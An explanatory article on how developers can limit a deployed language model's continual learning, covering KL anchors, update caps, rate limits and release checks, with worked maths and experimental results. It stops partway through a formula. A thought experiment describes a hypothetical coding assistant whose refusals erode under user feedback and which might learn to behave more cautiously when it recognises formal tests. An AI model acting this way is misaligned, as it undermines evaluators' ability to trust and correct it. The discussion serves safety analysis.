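# What it costs to limit how far deployed AI models can learn, and whether competition loosens the limits

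## How limits on a deployed model's learning work

Continual learning is the persistent updating of an AI model during deployment, while people are using it. Almost no large language model on the market does this. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and developers normally stop adjusting them before release. If they let the weights keep changing, they will want to keep the model close to the version they tested. Any limit that does this will also block some learning that users would have liked. How much it blocks, and whether a company under commercial pressure would accept the loss, depends a good deal on the kind of limit.

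### From a frozen model to one that keeps learning

Companies usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it, and then deploy it, so users get the same model that was tested. Any feedback the company collects in the meantime goes into a later version, which goes through its own tests. A chatbot can remember a user's name without any change to its weights, because the product stores notes in a separate database and looks them up, as the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. These notes are easy to delete, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a single lesson from the weights.

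*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) compares two versions of an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. The frozen version finished training in January, so it has no information about software libraries released in March. It also cannot learn a team's coding conventions, and it repeats a mistake even after a hundred corrections. In the other version, every accepted suggestion, rejection and correction changes the model's weights, so these problems should mostly go away over six months.

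Over the same six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it ends up knowing more about exploiting them than it did when testers checked it. Users also object to refusals, saying that they need the code for penetration testing, and many of them are telling the truth. An update rule that favours satisfied users will therefore make CodeBot refuse less. CodeBot might also learn to recognise formal tests and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere. None of this requires an attacker, but it is a thought experiment, and nobody knows how fast each change would happen.

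### Why anyone would limit the updates

One reason to limit a deployed model's learning is that an evaluation covers only the version tested. If the model keeps learning, a test report from January no longer describes the model people are using in June. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that this "loss of certification", rather than computing time, is the main drawback of continual learning in deployment. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside sign-offs each apply to one exact set of weights, so a changed model needs new ones.

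Passing a safety test does not guarantee that a model will still pass after a small update. In the *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) experiments, models built for the purpose passed safety tests and then failed them after a single harmless training step. The result shows what testing can miss, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary models break.

The other reason is that new training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. CodeBot's refusals are stored in the same weights as its knowledge of Python. Neural networks trained on something new tend to lose what they had already learned, a long-known problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark on which training a model on a series of new tasks weakened its general ability, instruction following and safety alignment. The survey also describes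 work suggesting that part of the measured damage is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

Today's frozen models do not fit the cycle perfectly either. *Silent Updates* (2026) covers nine AI providers, seven of which publish quantitative safety results, and finds no public mechanism that ties those results to the version a customer is using. Continual learning would make this gap between published results and the model in use much wider.

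### Four kinds of limit

All four start from a reference model, the vetted version against which the developer measures change. They differ in what they measure, and therefore in which changes they allow.

An anchor is a training penalty that grows as the model moves away from the reference model. In a common form, training maximises

reward − β × KL(updated model, reference model)

where β, the penalty strength, sets how tight the anchor is. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution over outputs lies from another. Take a request to which the model can respond in only two ways. The reference model refuses 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and the updated model refuses 80% and complies 20%. For each outcome, multiply the updated probability by the natural logarithm of the updated probability over the reference probability, then add up:

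0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044 nats

If refusals had dropped to 50%, the same calculation would give about 0.51 nats. That shift is four times as large, but the divergence is more than eleven times as large. The divergence between identical models is zero.

An anchor blocks changes whose divergence penalty exceeds the reward they add, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of divergence. The divergence is also usually averaged over many prompts, which can hide a concentrated change. If the refusal rate falls from 90% to 50% on one prompt in a hundred and nothing else changes, the average divergence is only 0.005 nats, about a ninth of what it is when the mild shift above applies to every prompt. Some older anchors penalise changes to the weights instead of the outputs, with a heavier penalty on weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

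An update cap is a hard limit on the total change from the reference model, even if a larger change would increase reward. Liu and colleagues built an unusually literal cap for compressed models, which store each weight as one of sixteen codes. Rounding to those codes leaves an unused interval around each stored value, and their method writes new knowledge only inside that interval. Rounding the updated weights recovers the released file, and subtracting the update restores the original model.

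Every limit trades stability against plasticity. Stability is how well a model keeps the behaviour and skills it already had, and plasticity is how well it can still learn something new. Liu and colleagues saw this trade-off when they taught an 8-billion-weight model six tasks in a row. In the first of two runs, the model kept at least 94% of what it had first learned on every earlier task, while its score on a newly taught task fell from 0.761 at the start of the sequence to 0.376 at the end. The cap does not explain all of this stability, because the runs also used replay, which mixes old material into new training. In a smaller model, total recall fell by more than half when the researchers switched replay off.

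Limiting how far a model's weights can move also does not limit how much its behaviour can change. When the same researchers took an update that had already gone wrong and forced its weights back inside the permitted intervals, the model was still useless at predicting text. They say that the release's test results do not carry over to the updated model. The cap only ensures that the updated weights stay within a known distance of the released ones and that the release can be restored.

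A rate limit caps how often a model can be updated, for example to once a week, or how far each update can move its weights. It slows change but doesn't limit the total, because small weekly updates can eventually add up to a change of any size. It is mainly useful for giving testers time to notice how the model is changing.

A release check is a set of behavioural tests that an updated model must pass before it serves users, with rollback to the last good version if it fails. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends running each update against a fixed set of requests and a fresh set, and counting the share of requests whose outcome differs from the previous version's, such as a request that was answered before and is now refused. A changed outcome isn't necessarily a failure, but people can use the changes to decide which requests to inspect. The count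 doesn't include answers that have become wrong, because the outcome is still an answer, so developers also need to score correctness.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss changes that build up gradually. If half a percent of outcomes change at each of 40 updates, as many as 20% could differ from the reference model without any single comparison looking alarming. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continually training an already capable model, therefore treats change from the starting version as the quantity to measure, including changes in abilities that nobody meant to alter.

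A release check blocks only the problems its tests detect. In one set of trials in *Beyond Update Counts* (2026), all six updates made through small trainable add-ons to the model passed the test of immediate learning, but none passed the tests of whether the learning lasted and whether unrelated answers stayed the same. A check that tested only immediate learning would have approved all six.

### What a limit costs

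The share of learning lost to a limit is one minus the ratio of the gain on the new task with the limit to the gain without it. Suppose CodeBot solves 40% of problems that use a new library. Unlimited updating would raise that to 80%, and updating under an anchor raises it to 70%. The gains are 40 points and 30 points, so the share lost is 1 − 30/40, or 25%.

The share of learning lost to a limit can be negative, because a limit sometimes helps a model learn by stopping it from fitting noise in its feedback. The share is meaningless when the gain without the limit is close to zero. Calculating it requires testing the model with and without the limit, which many experiments do not do. The fall from 0.761 to 0.376 in the six-task run is between early and late tasks under the same cap, so it is not a share of learning lost. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues removed the cap and found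 no measurable functional gain, which would put the share lost there near zero.

It also matters when one measures. Under a rate limit CodeBot might have gained 10 of the 40 points after a month and all 40 after six, so the share lost goes from 75% to nothing. Whether that counts as a large cost depends on which kind of loss one has in mind, and people often run three of them together:

- Failure to learn new tasks. CodeBot never becomes good with the new library, however long it trains. The final score shows this.
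- Lag behind a changing world. CodeBot does learn that a function has been replaced, but recommends the old one for weeks first. The final score misses this entirely, and one has to add up the errors along the way.
- Failure to fit individual users. CodeBot serves the average programmer well and still ignores the conventions of one particular team. An average over all users can hide this.

A loose anchor with a slow schedule may not reduce performance on new tasks but may delay learning a lot, while a tight cap with hourly updates may reduce performance on new tasks a lot but cause no delay. A single measure of the harm from limiting learning would not distinguish between these effects.

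### Forgetting skills and drifting in values

People also confuse two things the limits might protect, a model's abilities and its values. Forgetting is a fall in performance on earlier tasks after training on new ones. Value drift is a change in what the model is inclined to do with its abilities, including what it refuses, how honest it is and whose interests it favours. Either can happen without the other. CodeBot could become willing to write malware with no drop in its coding score, or it could get worse at an old programming language and still refuse the same requests.

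The two overlap, since later training can overwrite a refusal much as it can overwrite a fact. But CodeBot's refusals eroded because it learned from its users that people who push back are usually legitimate. A method that is good at preventing overwriting may not prevent this kind of learning.

Most experiments measure only forgetting. Kanan, Mundt and colleagues note in *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, the report of an October 2025 seminar, that researchers typically measure it by retesting a model on earlier tasks. They add that losses of facts, reasoning and core behaviours may not matter equally, and that systematic large-scale comparisons of methods are largely missing. The main results of Liu and colleagues use the usual measures of how well a model recalls facts, predicts text and answers standard questions. A reported finding that some limit preserved a model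 generally means that the model kept its scores on tests like these.

Value drift can be measured, but the measurements are noisy. A model answers differently each time, and the AI judge that grades the answers makes errors, so two runs of an unchanged model can appear to differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) first measured how much apparent drift is only noise, then produced drift of known strength by training two models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. Such work is recent, and there is far more evidence on skills than on values.

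### How common weight updating is now

Updating a model's weights after deployment is still rare. Downes (2026), in his commentary on *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, wrote in late November 2026 that large language models are normally trained and then frozen. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose core business involves some form of continual learning. Much of what has arrived so far, however, consists of memory, revised instructions and human-approved changes outside the weights. Gradient Flow expects routine weight updating to come later, and first in high-volume work with clear feedback. The company Cursor already does this with its coding model, updating it from user feedback as often as every five hours, with a release check each time, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving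 Composer through real-time RL*.

The preprint Downes was commenting on is much more modest than its title. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself, and its best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions made no edit or broke themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Each session also restarted from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The preprint calls for a person to approve every model that results from such an edit, which amounts to a release check.

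## Why an anchor costs most on unfamiliar tasks

An anchor blocks little of what a model could learn on a task that the reference model already solves fairly often, but the usual kind of anchor can block most of it on a task that the reference model almost never solves. In an idealised case, one can calculate how much learning is lost from the strength of the KL penalty, β, and the reference model's success rate. The calculation makes assumptions that don't hold in real training, and some of these departures mean that an anchor blocks less learning than the theory predicts.

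### The best model an anchor allows

For each prompt, anchored training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the updated model gives each answer with probability

reference probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

where exp(x) means e to the power x, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward.

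*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof that training's best possible result is the distribution above. The quantity that training maximises equals β ln Z minus β times the updated model's divergence from that distribution. The updated model does not affect β ln Z, and a divergence is never negative, so the quantity is largest when the model matches the distribution exactly and the divergence is zero. In physics, the same formula is called the Boltzmann distribution, with temperature in place of β. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

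The formula multiplies an answer's original probability, so the starting point matters a great deal. At β = 0.25, one extra point of reward makes an answer e⁴, or about 55, times as likely relative to the alternatives. That is plenty for an answer that was already fairly common, but one that started at one in a million stays very rare, and one that started at zero stays at zero.

### The gap in success rates

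In August 2026, researchers at Meituan and Nanyang Technological University worked out what this means for tasks with right and wrong answers, in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. Write q for the reference model's success rate and z for the updated model's. The divergence then splits into a sum of

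- z ln(z/q) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − q)), for the change in the success rate
- z × the divergence among correct answers, for changes in which correct answers the model prefers
- (1 − z) × the divergence among incorrect answers, for changes in which mistakes it makes

Only a change in the success rate earns any reward. The best anchored model therefore keeps the reference model's relative preferences among correct answers, and among incorrect ones, and spends all its divergence on being right more often. That leaves a problem with one unknown, z. Setting the derivative to zero gives

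ln(z/(1 − z)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + 1/β

The expression ln(q/(1 − q)) is the logarithm of the odds of success, which statisticians call logit(q). The function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) turns log-odds back into a probability, so the best success rate is

σ(logit(q) + 1/β)

Here logit(q) is where the reference model starts, and 1/β is how far the anchor lets training move it.

Suppose CodeBot has to learn two new libraries. One resembles an older library, and the reference model already solves 30% of the problems that use it. The other is unlike anything in the training data, and the reference model solves 1%. At β = 0.25, 1/β is 4:

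- From 30%: logit(0.3) = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847. Adding 4 gives 3.153, and σ(3.153) = 1/(1 + 0.0427) ≈ 0.959, or about 96%.
- From 1%: logit(0.01) = ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.595. Adding 4 gives −0.595, and σ(−0.595) = 1/(1 + 1.813) ≈ 0.3555, or about 36%.

Without the anchor, the best possible success rate would be 100% for both. The share of learning lost then simplifies to

1 ÷ (1 + q × (e^(1/β) − 1))

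which is about 6% for the familiar library and 65% for the unfamiliar one. At this β, half the learning is lost on a task that the reference model solves about 1.9% of the time, and nearly all of it on much rarer successes.

The developer could loosen the anchor by lowering β. To get the unfamiliar library to 90%, training must move the log-odds from −4.595 to 2.197, an increase of 6.792, so β has to fall to 1/6.792, or about 0.147. But training could then multiply the odds of anything that earns one point by 891, compared with 55 at the old β.

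The formula does not distinguish desirable behaviour from undesirable behaviour that earns the same reward. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain request 99% of the time, and users reward CodeBot with one point whenever it complies. The same arithmetic limits compliance to 36% under the original anchor and allows 90% under the looser one. The effect that limits learning on unfamiliar tasks also protects against unfamiliar misbehaviour, so changing β alone cannot weaken one without weakening the other.

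Replacing the reference model has a similar result. If the developer vets the 36% version and makes it the new reference, a second round of anchored training adds another 4 to the log-odds and reaches about 97%. The anchor then only slows learning. It also only slows any other change that users reward, unless the developer catches that change when vetting the model between rounds.

### Measuring the divergence the other way round

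KL divergence depends on which model comes first. The anchor above averages over the updated model's answers, which researchers call reverse KL, and it penalises a model heavily for giving answers that the reference model rarely gives. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, so the heavy penalty falls on abandoning answers that the reference model often gives. The best success rate under a forward-KL anchor is

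(1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq)) ÷ 2

At β = 0.25, this gives (0.75 + √0.8625)/2 ≈ 0.84 for the familiar library and (0.75 + √0.5725)/2 ≈ 0.75 for the unfamiliar one. The table adds two more starting points, and its last column shows the reverse-KL divergence a model needs to reach 90%.

| Reference model's success rate | Best rate, reverse KL | Share of learning lost | Best rate, forward KL | Share of learning lost | Nats needed to reach 90% |
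|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96% | 6% | 84% | 23% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 86% | 16% | 78% | 24% | 1.76 |
| 1% | 36% | 65% | 75% | 25% | 3.82 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5.89 |

A forward-KL anchor of this strength lowers the best achievable success rate by about the same amount however unfamiliar the task is. The penalty grows without bound as the updated model's probability of giving the reference model's many wrong answers approaches zero, and this limits the success rate. Familiarity does matter when the forward anchor is tighter. At β = 1, the best success rate is √q, where q is the starting rate. That is 55% for a model that starts at 30% and 10% for one that starts at 1%.

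The table doesn't show that forward KL is better overall, because the two anchors are not equally strict at the same β. Forward KL also gives weaker protection against a rare behaviour that users start to reward. Under it, CodeBot would comply 75% of the time with the request it used to refuse 99% of the time. The same researchers propose a third design, which anchors only the model's relative preferences among correct answers. In theory, this design leaves no gap in the success rate, but it needs a reliable way to check which answers are correct.

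### The same calculation for an update cap

An update cap fixes the divergence in advance. The best capped model has the same form as the best anchored one, as Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, explains, with β set to whatever value uses up the cap exactly. The cost of reaching a given success rate is therefore the success-rate part of the divergence on its own. To reach 90%:

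- From 30%: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) = 0.989 − 0.195 ≈ 0.79 nats
- From 1%: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99) = 4.050 − 0.229 ≈ 3.82 nats

A cap of 0.79 nats would let CodeBot go from 30% to 90% on the familiar library, but only from 1% to about 30% on the unfamiliar one. Each further tenfold drop in the starting rate raises the cap needed to reach 90% by about 2.1 nats.

These divergences are per prompt, so a rare task uses little of a cap on the average over all prompts. If only one prompt in a hundred uses the unfamiliar library, learning it to 90% adds 0.038 nats to the average. Rarity does not weaken an anchor's effect, because averaging shrinks the reward from a rare task by the same factor as the divergence. A rare new skill could therefore fit easily under an average cap, if other learning has not used up the cap, and an anchor could still prevent two thirds of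 the learning.

All of this concerns caps on a model's outputs. A cap on the weights, such as the one Liu and colleagues built for compressed models, does not translate into a fixed number of nats.

### A ceiling for any kind of reward

Many rewards are scores on a scale, for which the success-rate formulas do not work. A more general result, which Mroueh's 2024 paper derives, limits the gain in average reward from a given divergence:

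gain ≤ √(2v × KL)

Here v describes how widely rewards vary across the reference model's own answers. Because of the square root, doubling the ceiling takes four times the divergence.

The bound follows from the anchored optimum. If rewards are measured relative to the reference model's average, the gain is the updated model's average reward. For any model, average reward − β × KL is at most β ln Z, so the gain is at most β × KL + β ln Z for any β. If the rewards are well behaved in the sense below, β ln Z is at most v/(2β), so the gain is at most β × KL + v/(2β). Choosing β = √(v/(2 × KL)) makes these two terms equal and gives a bound of √(2v × KL).

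The bound has three conditions:

- The rewards must be sub-Gaussian under the reference model, which roughly means that extreme scores are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v. Formally, the average of exp(t × (reward − mean)) must be at most exp(t²v/2) for every number t.
- The updated model must give no answer that has zero probability under the reference model.
- The divergence must be finite.

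The ceiling does not depend on the training method, so a better algorithm cannot exceed it. If very high scores are more common among the reference model's answers than in a bell curve, the ceiling can be higher, with an extra term proportional to the divergence. Raising the ceiling therefore means starting from a different reference model.

For rewards of 0 or 1, v is at most 1/4, and the bound becomes gain ≤ √(KL/2). This is Pinsker's inequality, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) states as KL ≥ 2(z − q)². The bound is close for the familiar library, where 0.79 nats allow a gain of at most 63 percentage points and the actual gain is 60. For the unfamiliar library, 3.82 nats would allow 138 points, but no gain can exceed 100, so the bound has no effect.

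The mistake is using the same v for both libraries. *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (Marchal and Arbel, 2017) gives the smallest valid v for a 0-or-1 reward as (1 − 2q)/(2 ln((1 − q)/q)), which is 0.236 when q is 30% and 0.107 when q is 1%. With these values, the ceilings become 61 and 90 points, against actual gains of 60 and 89. So the general bound also shows the effect of familiarity if v reflects how rarely the reference model succeeds.

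The actual gain can be smaller than the ceiling. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best anchored model's gain is exactly β times the sum of the forward and reverse divergences. For the unfamiliar library at β = 0.25, that is 0.25 × (0.993 + 0.389) ≈ 0.345, or about 35 points, which matches the rise from 1% to 36%. The square-root ceiling for the same 0.993 nats, with the smaller v, is 46 points.

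### How real training departs from the theory

**Training may never reach the optimum.** Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a model of 1 billion weights and giving safe answers with one of 7 billion. They drew 10,000 answers per prompt from each starting model to estimate the largest gain possible at each level of divergence. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, fell well short of that gain at every level tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-N, which draws several answers from the unchanged model and keeps the highest-scoring one, came close, but it involves no learning, so the training algorithms' shortfall matters more for continual learning. These algorithms use more divergence for each point of reward, so an update cap sacrifices more reward in practice than the formula implies.

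The effect on the share of learning lost is less clear, because poor training also reduces what the model would gain with no limit. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce correct answers that the model produces. If the model tries eight answers per prompt, at least one is correct 94% of the time at a success rate of 30%, but only 8% of the time at a success rate of 1%. Some of the lost learning that the formula attributes to the anchor might not have happened even without it.

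GRPO also rescales rewards, dividing them by their standard deviation among the answers to a prompt, so a correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare. Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that this replaces the 1/β in the success-rate formula with roughly 1/(β√(p(1 − p))), where p is the success rate in the previous round of training. The new term is always at least about 2/β. At β = 0.25, the unfamiliar library would therefore reach at least 97%, if training found the optimum in each round. The 36% figure applies only to plain rewards, and β is a poor guide to an anchor's tightness unless one knows how the algorithm scales rewards. The Meituan and Nanyang researchers used GRPO in their language-model experiments, so their formula does not directly predict those results.

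**The anchor may not cover the new task.** The theorem assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts, but they did not in the researchers' language-model experiments. The models learned mathematics and then general chat, and during the chat stage the penalty applied only to mathematics prompts. Such an anchor doesn't directly penalize changes to chat answers, so it should limit learning on chat less than the formula predicts, but it also doesn't directly prevent bad changes to those answers. A developer who wants to protect behaviour on whatever users ask next would have to anchor the new prompts too and accept a tighter limit on learning.

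Part of the measured gain may come from exploiting errors in the reward. Losing that part doesn't harm users, so the formula would overstate the harm.

**Tasks share weights.** The theory assumes a model can change its answers to one prompt without affecting any others, and change its success rate without changing anything else about those answers. Real networks cannot do this so cleanly, so an anchor restricts learning more than the theory predicts. If learning the unfamiliar library also shifted CodeBot's preferences among correct solutions by 0.5 nats, reaching 90% success would take an extra 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 nats, with no benefit. An anchor on old prompts can also block learning on new ones when both depend on the same weights.

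Sharing can also lower it. Practice on the familiar library may teach CodeBot something about the unfamiliar one. If that raises its success rate there from 1% to 10% with little extra divergence, much of the difficulty is gone. We can't tell from the theory which effect is larger, because that depends on how much the tasks have in common inside a particular network.

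## How much learning anchors block in experiments

In experiments, a loose anchor usually blocks little or no learning, while a tight one can block most of it. Researchers disagree about whether some setting in between also prevents forgetting. The models could already do most of the tested tasks fairly well. The theory predicts that anchors block the least learning on such tasks, so they could block more on tasks that a model almost never solves.

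### Loose and tight anchors

The most complete measurements come from Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained four Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights, separately on each of five writing tasks: simplifying a text, replying with empathy, writing a question that a passage answers, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines. Each task had 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and the results are averages over seven runs with different random seeds.

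This was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Here β sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to prediction error, so its values are not comparable with those in the reward formulas. The researchers trained only LoRA adapters, small add-ons that made up less than 0.5% of each model's size.

They measured learning as the rise in a text-similarity score on the new task, and forgetting as the fall in a model's average score on six general tests, including coding, instruction following and general knowledge. Some runs also used replay, which here meant mixing ordinary web text into the training.

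| Replay examples per new example | β | Gain on new task | Share of learning lost | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (no anchor) | 2.5 | 0% | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 2.7 | −8% | 8.4 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 28% | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 72% | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 4% | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.6 | −4% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 40% | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 84% | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0% | 4.6 |
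| 3 | 0.001 | 2.7 | −8% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 32% | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 84% | −0.1 |

Seven replay examples per new example gave almost the same results as three. (For three replay examples without an anchor, Riemer and colleagues print an average gain of 2.7, but their figures for the four models average about 2.5.)

Without any limit, the models forgot a lot. The largest one dropped 20.9 points on the general tests, which left it slightly below the smallest model's score before training. The loosest anchor nearly halved the average forgetting, and all four models learned slightly more with it than without it. Preventing almost all the forgetting with an anchor alone meant losing 28% of the learning, and preventing the rest meant losing 72%.

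The 28% is an average over models that differed a lot. At β = 0.01, the share lost was 35% for the smallest model, 14% and 15% for the two middle-sized models, and 41% for the largest. The share lost shows no obvious trend with size, so I would not use the average to predict it for any particular model.

The similarity score is also a weak measure of learning. It compares a model's text with one reference answer, so a model can gain points by copying the length and phrasing of the reference headlines, and lose points by writing an equally good headline in different words. Some of the learning that the tight anchor blocked may therefore have been changes in style. The models already scored about 81 before training, and unlimited training added 2.5 points. With gains this small, rounding alone means the 28% could be anywhere from 24% to 31%.

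### Replay, and models that write their own

Replay reduced forgetting while blocking less learning than the anchor did. Replaying one web text per training example cut forgetting by about two thirds and blocked almost no learning, and adding the loosest anchor cut the remaining forgetting by about half. But replay takes more computing time, because one replay example per new example doubles the amount of training and three quadruple it.

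A developer that no longer has a model's original training data needs a substitute, which is why Riemer and colleagues used public web text. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead used text generated by a frozen copy of the model. They trained the model on the new task with a KL penalty that applied only to the generated text. The penalty discourages the model from changing its predictions on text like its old training data. It restricts the model's answers on the new task only where they depend on the same weights as those predictions.

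In one experiment, researchers taught a Llama model with about a billion weights to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get the replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it wrote things like medical abstracts, fairy-tale histories and Python code. With a KL penalty on this text, the model learned Verilog and forgot almost nothing on three tests of science and general knowledge.

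The two groups disagree on some points. Riemer and colleagues also tried self-generated replay, but the text wasn't varied enough to make a meaningful difference. Their web text worked well with ordinary next-word training, whereas Marek and colleagues found that next-word training on substitute text caused more forgetting than no replay. They suggest this may be because the model has to learn the unfamiliar text as well as the new task. A KL penalty on the same text only discourages changes in the model's predictions, and it worked about as well as the penalty on self-generated text.

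Replay blocks more learning when a model has no room left. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues trained models of this size on English and then taught them Spanish. A model that had seen 20 words or word pieces per weight could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, but one that had seen about 17,000 per weight lost some English with every improvement in Spanish. Under a strong penalty, models trained that heavily never reached the target for Spanish. Companies often train small models for a very long time because they are cheap to run, in some cases on up to 60,000 word pieces per weight. The same limit may block more learning in those models than in the large research models.

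### Anchoring only the correct answers

An ordinary anchor holds on to a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The anchor proposed in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* covers only the correct ones, which in theory leaves the success rate free to rise. To protect a model's mathematics while it learns to chat, the method works as follows:

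1. Before the chat training, the model answers 512 maths problems eight times each. The developer stores the answers, marks the correct ones, and drops any problem with no correct answer.
2. During the chat training, the current model answers a few of the remaining problems again.
3. Training raises the probability of the stored correct answers and lowers the probability of the correct answers that the current model gives. If the model still prefers the same correct answers as before, the two effects cancel out on average.

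The researchers tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. Each model first trained on 50,000 maths problems and then on about 7,500 chat prompts, where a separate model scored its replies. They compared the new anchor with full reverse-KL and forward-KL anchors, which also applied only to the maths problems.

The scores are normalised. For chat, 0 is the model's score before chat training and 100 is its score after chat training with no anchor, so a score of 85 means 15% of the learning was lost. For mathematics the scale is reversed, with 100 as the score before chat training and 0 as the score after chat training with no anchor, so a score of 72 means the anchor prevented 72% of the forgetting. The table converts the chat scores to shares of learning lost and gives the original maths scores.

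| Anchor | Chat learning lost, 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Maths score, 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | – | – | – | 45.9 | 58.6 | 69.8 |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.1 | 35.0 | 56.0 |
| Full reverse KL | 15% | −2% | 22% | 34.4 | 41.2 | 23.6 |
| Full forward KL | 7% | 2% | −2% | 35.8 | 52.1 | 62.3 |
| Correct answers only | −1% | −1% | −4% | 36.4 | 52.5 | 62.2 |

The correct-answer anchor did not reduce chat learning at any model size. But the models' mathematics scores still fell by 6 to 9.5 points, with the largest drops on the hardest problems. The largest model's score on olympiad problems fell from 57.6 to 41.0 with this anchor, compared with 39.0 without an anchor. The correct-answer anchor's advantage over a full forward-KL anchor was also small, except in how much chat the smallest model learned.

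The reverse-KL result for the largest model is strange. Its normalised maths score was −340, because the anchored model did far worse at maths than the model with no anchor. The normalisation exaggerates the gap. On one of the three maths tests, unanchored training lowered the score by only 5.5 points and reverse-KL training lowered it by 42.9, and dividing by the small number gives a score of −685. Still, a fall from 69.8 to 23.6 is severe. The researchers chose β for the ordinary anchors using only the 1.7-billion-weight model, and the 4-billion-weight model did badly on chat too. I suspect the 22% loss reflects a bad setting for that model more than the usual effect of an anchor.

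The success-rate formula also doesn't explain the 15% loss in the smallest model. The reverse-KL anchor used β = 0.001, which in theory leaves almost no gap even on the prompts it covers, and it did not cover the chat prompts. Possible causes include shared weights and noise in estimating the penalty from a few sampled answers.

The researchers also tried an extra term that pushes back whenever the model's success rate in mathematics falls below its old level. Developers seem likely to want such a term, but it reduced the smallest model's chat learning by about 8% and did not consistently preserve more mathematical ability.

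Two cautions apply to the claim that the correct-answer anchor has no drawbacks. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged pairs of chat replies without seeing their scores, it agreed with the scoring model about 75% of the time, excluding ties, so users might not notice some of the measured chat gain. The anchor also takes more computing. In the smallest model, the first training step took 323 seconds with this anchor and 205 seconds with no anchor.

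### When KL penalties fail, and an alternative

KL penalties did much worse in *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B on worked answers to financial questions, with a reverse-KL penalty on the answer text. Before this training, the model averaged 78.0 on five tests of general ability.

| β | Accuracy on finance | General ability afterwards |
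|---|---|---|
| 0 (no anchor) | 73.4 | 23.6 |
| 0.001 | 73.4 | 23.2 |
| 0.01 | 71.3 | 21.3 |
| 0.1 | 66.0 | 10.6 |

Here the tightest anchor reduced learning and made forgetting worse. On science questions, general ability ended between 60 and 64 at all three penalty strengths. The researchers did not run the science test without a penalty, so the results don't show how much forgetting the penalty prevented or how much learning it blocked.

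This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that β = 0.1 eliminated forgetting. Riemer and colleagues trained small adapters on short texts, while Chavan and colleagues trained every weight on long chains of reasoning. The latter can change a model much more, but no experiment tests these differences separately. In both cases the penalty applied to the new task's prompts, so it did not directly protect the model's answers on the general tests. Any indirect protection would depend on how the model generalises.

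Chavan and colleagues propose restricting the directions in which the weights can move. A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. Any such matrix can be split into separate channels, each of which picks up one pattern in the input and writes one pattern to the output with a certain strength. Earlier research had linked the strongest channels to important functions of the model. Their method, subspace tuning, protects the strongest 99% of channels and lets training change only what is left. If ordinary training would change the matrix by ΔW, subspace tuning changes it by

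(I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

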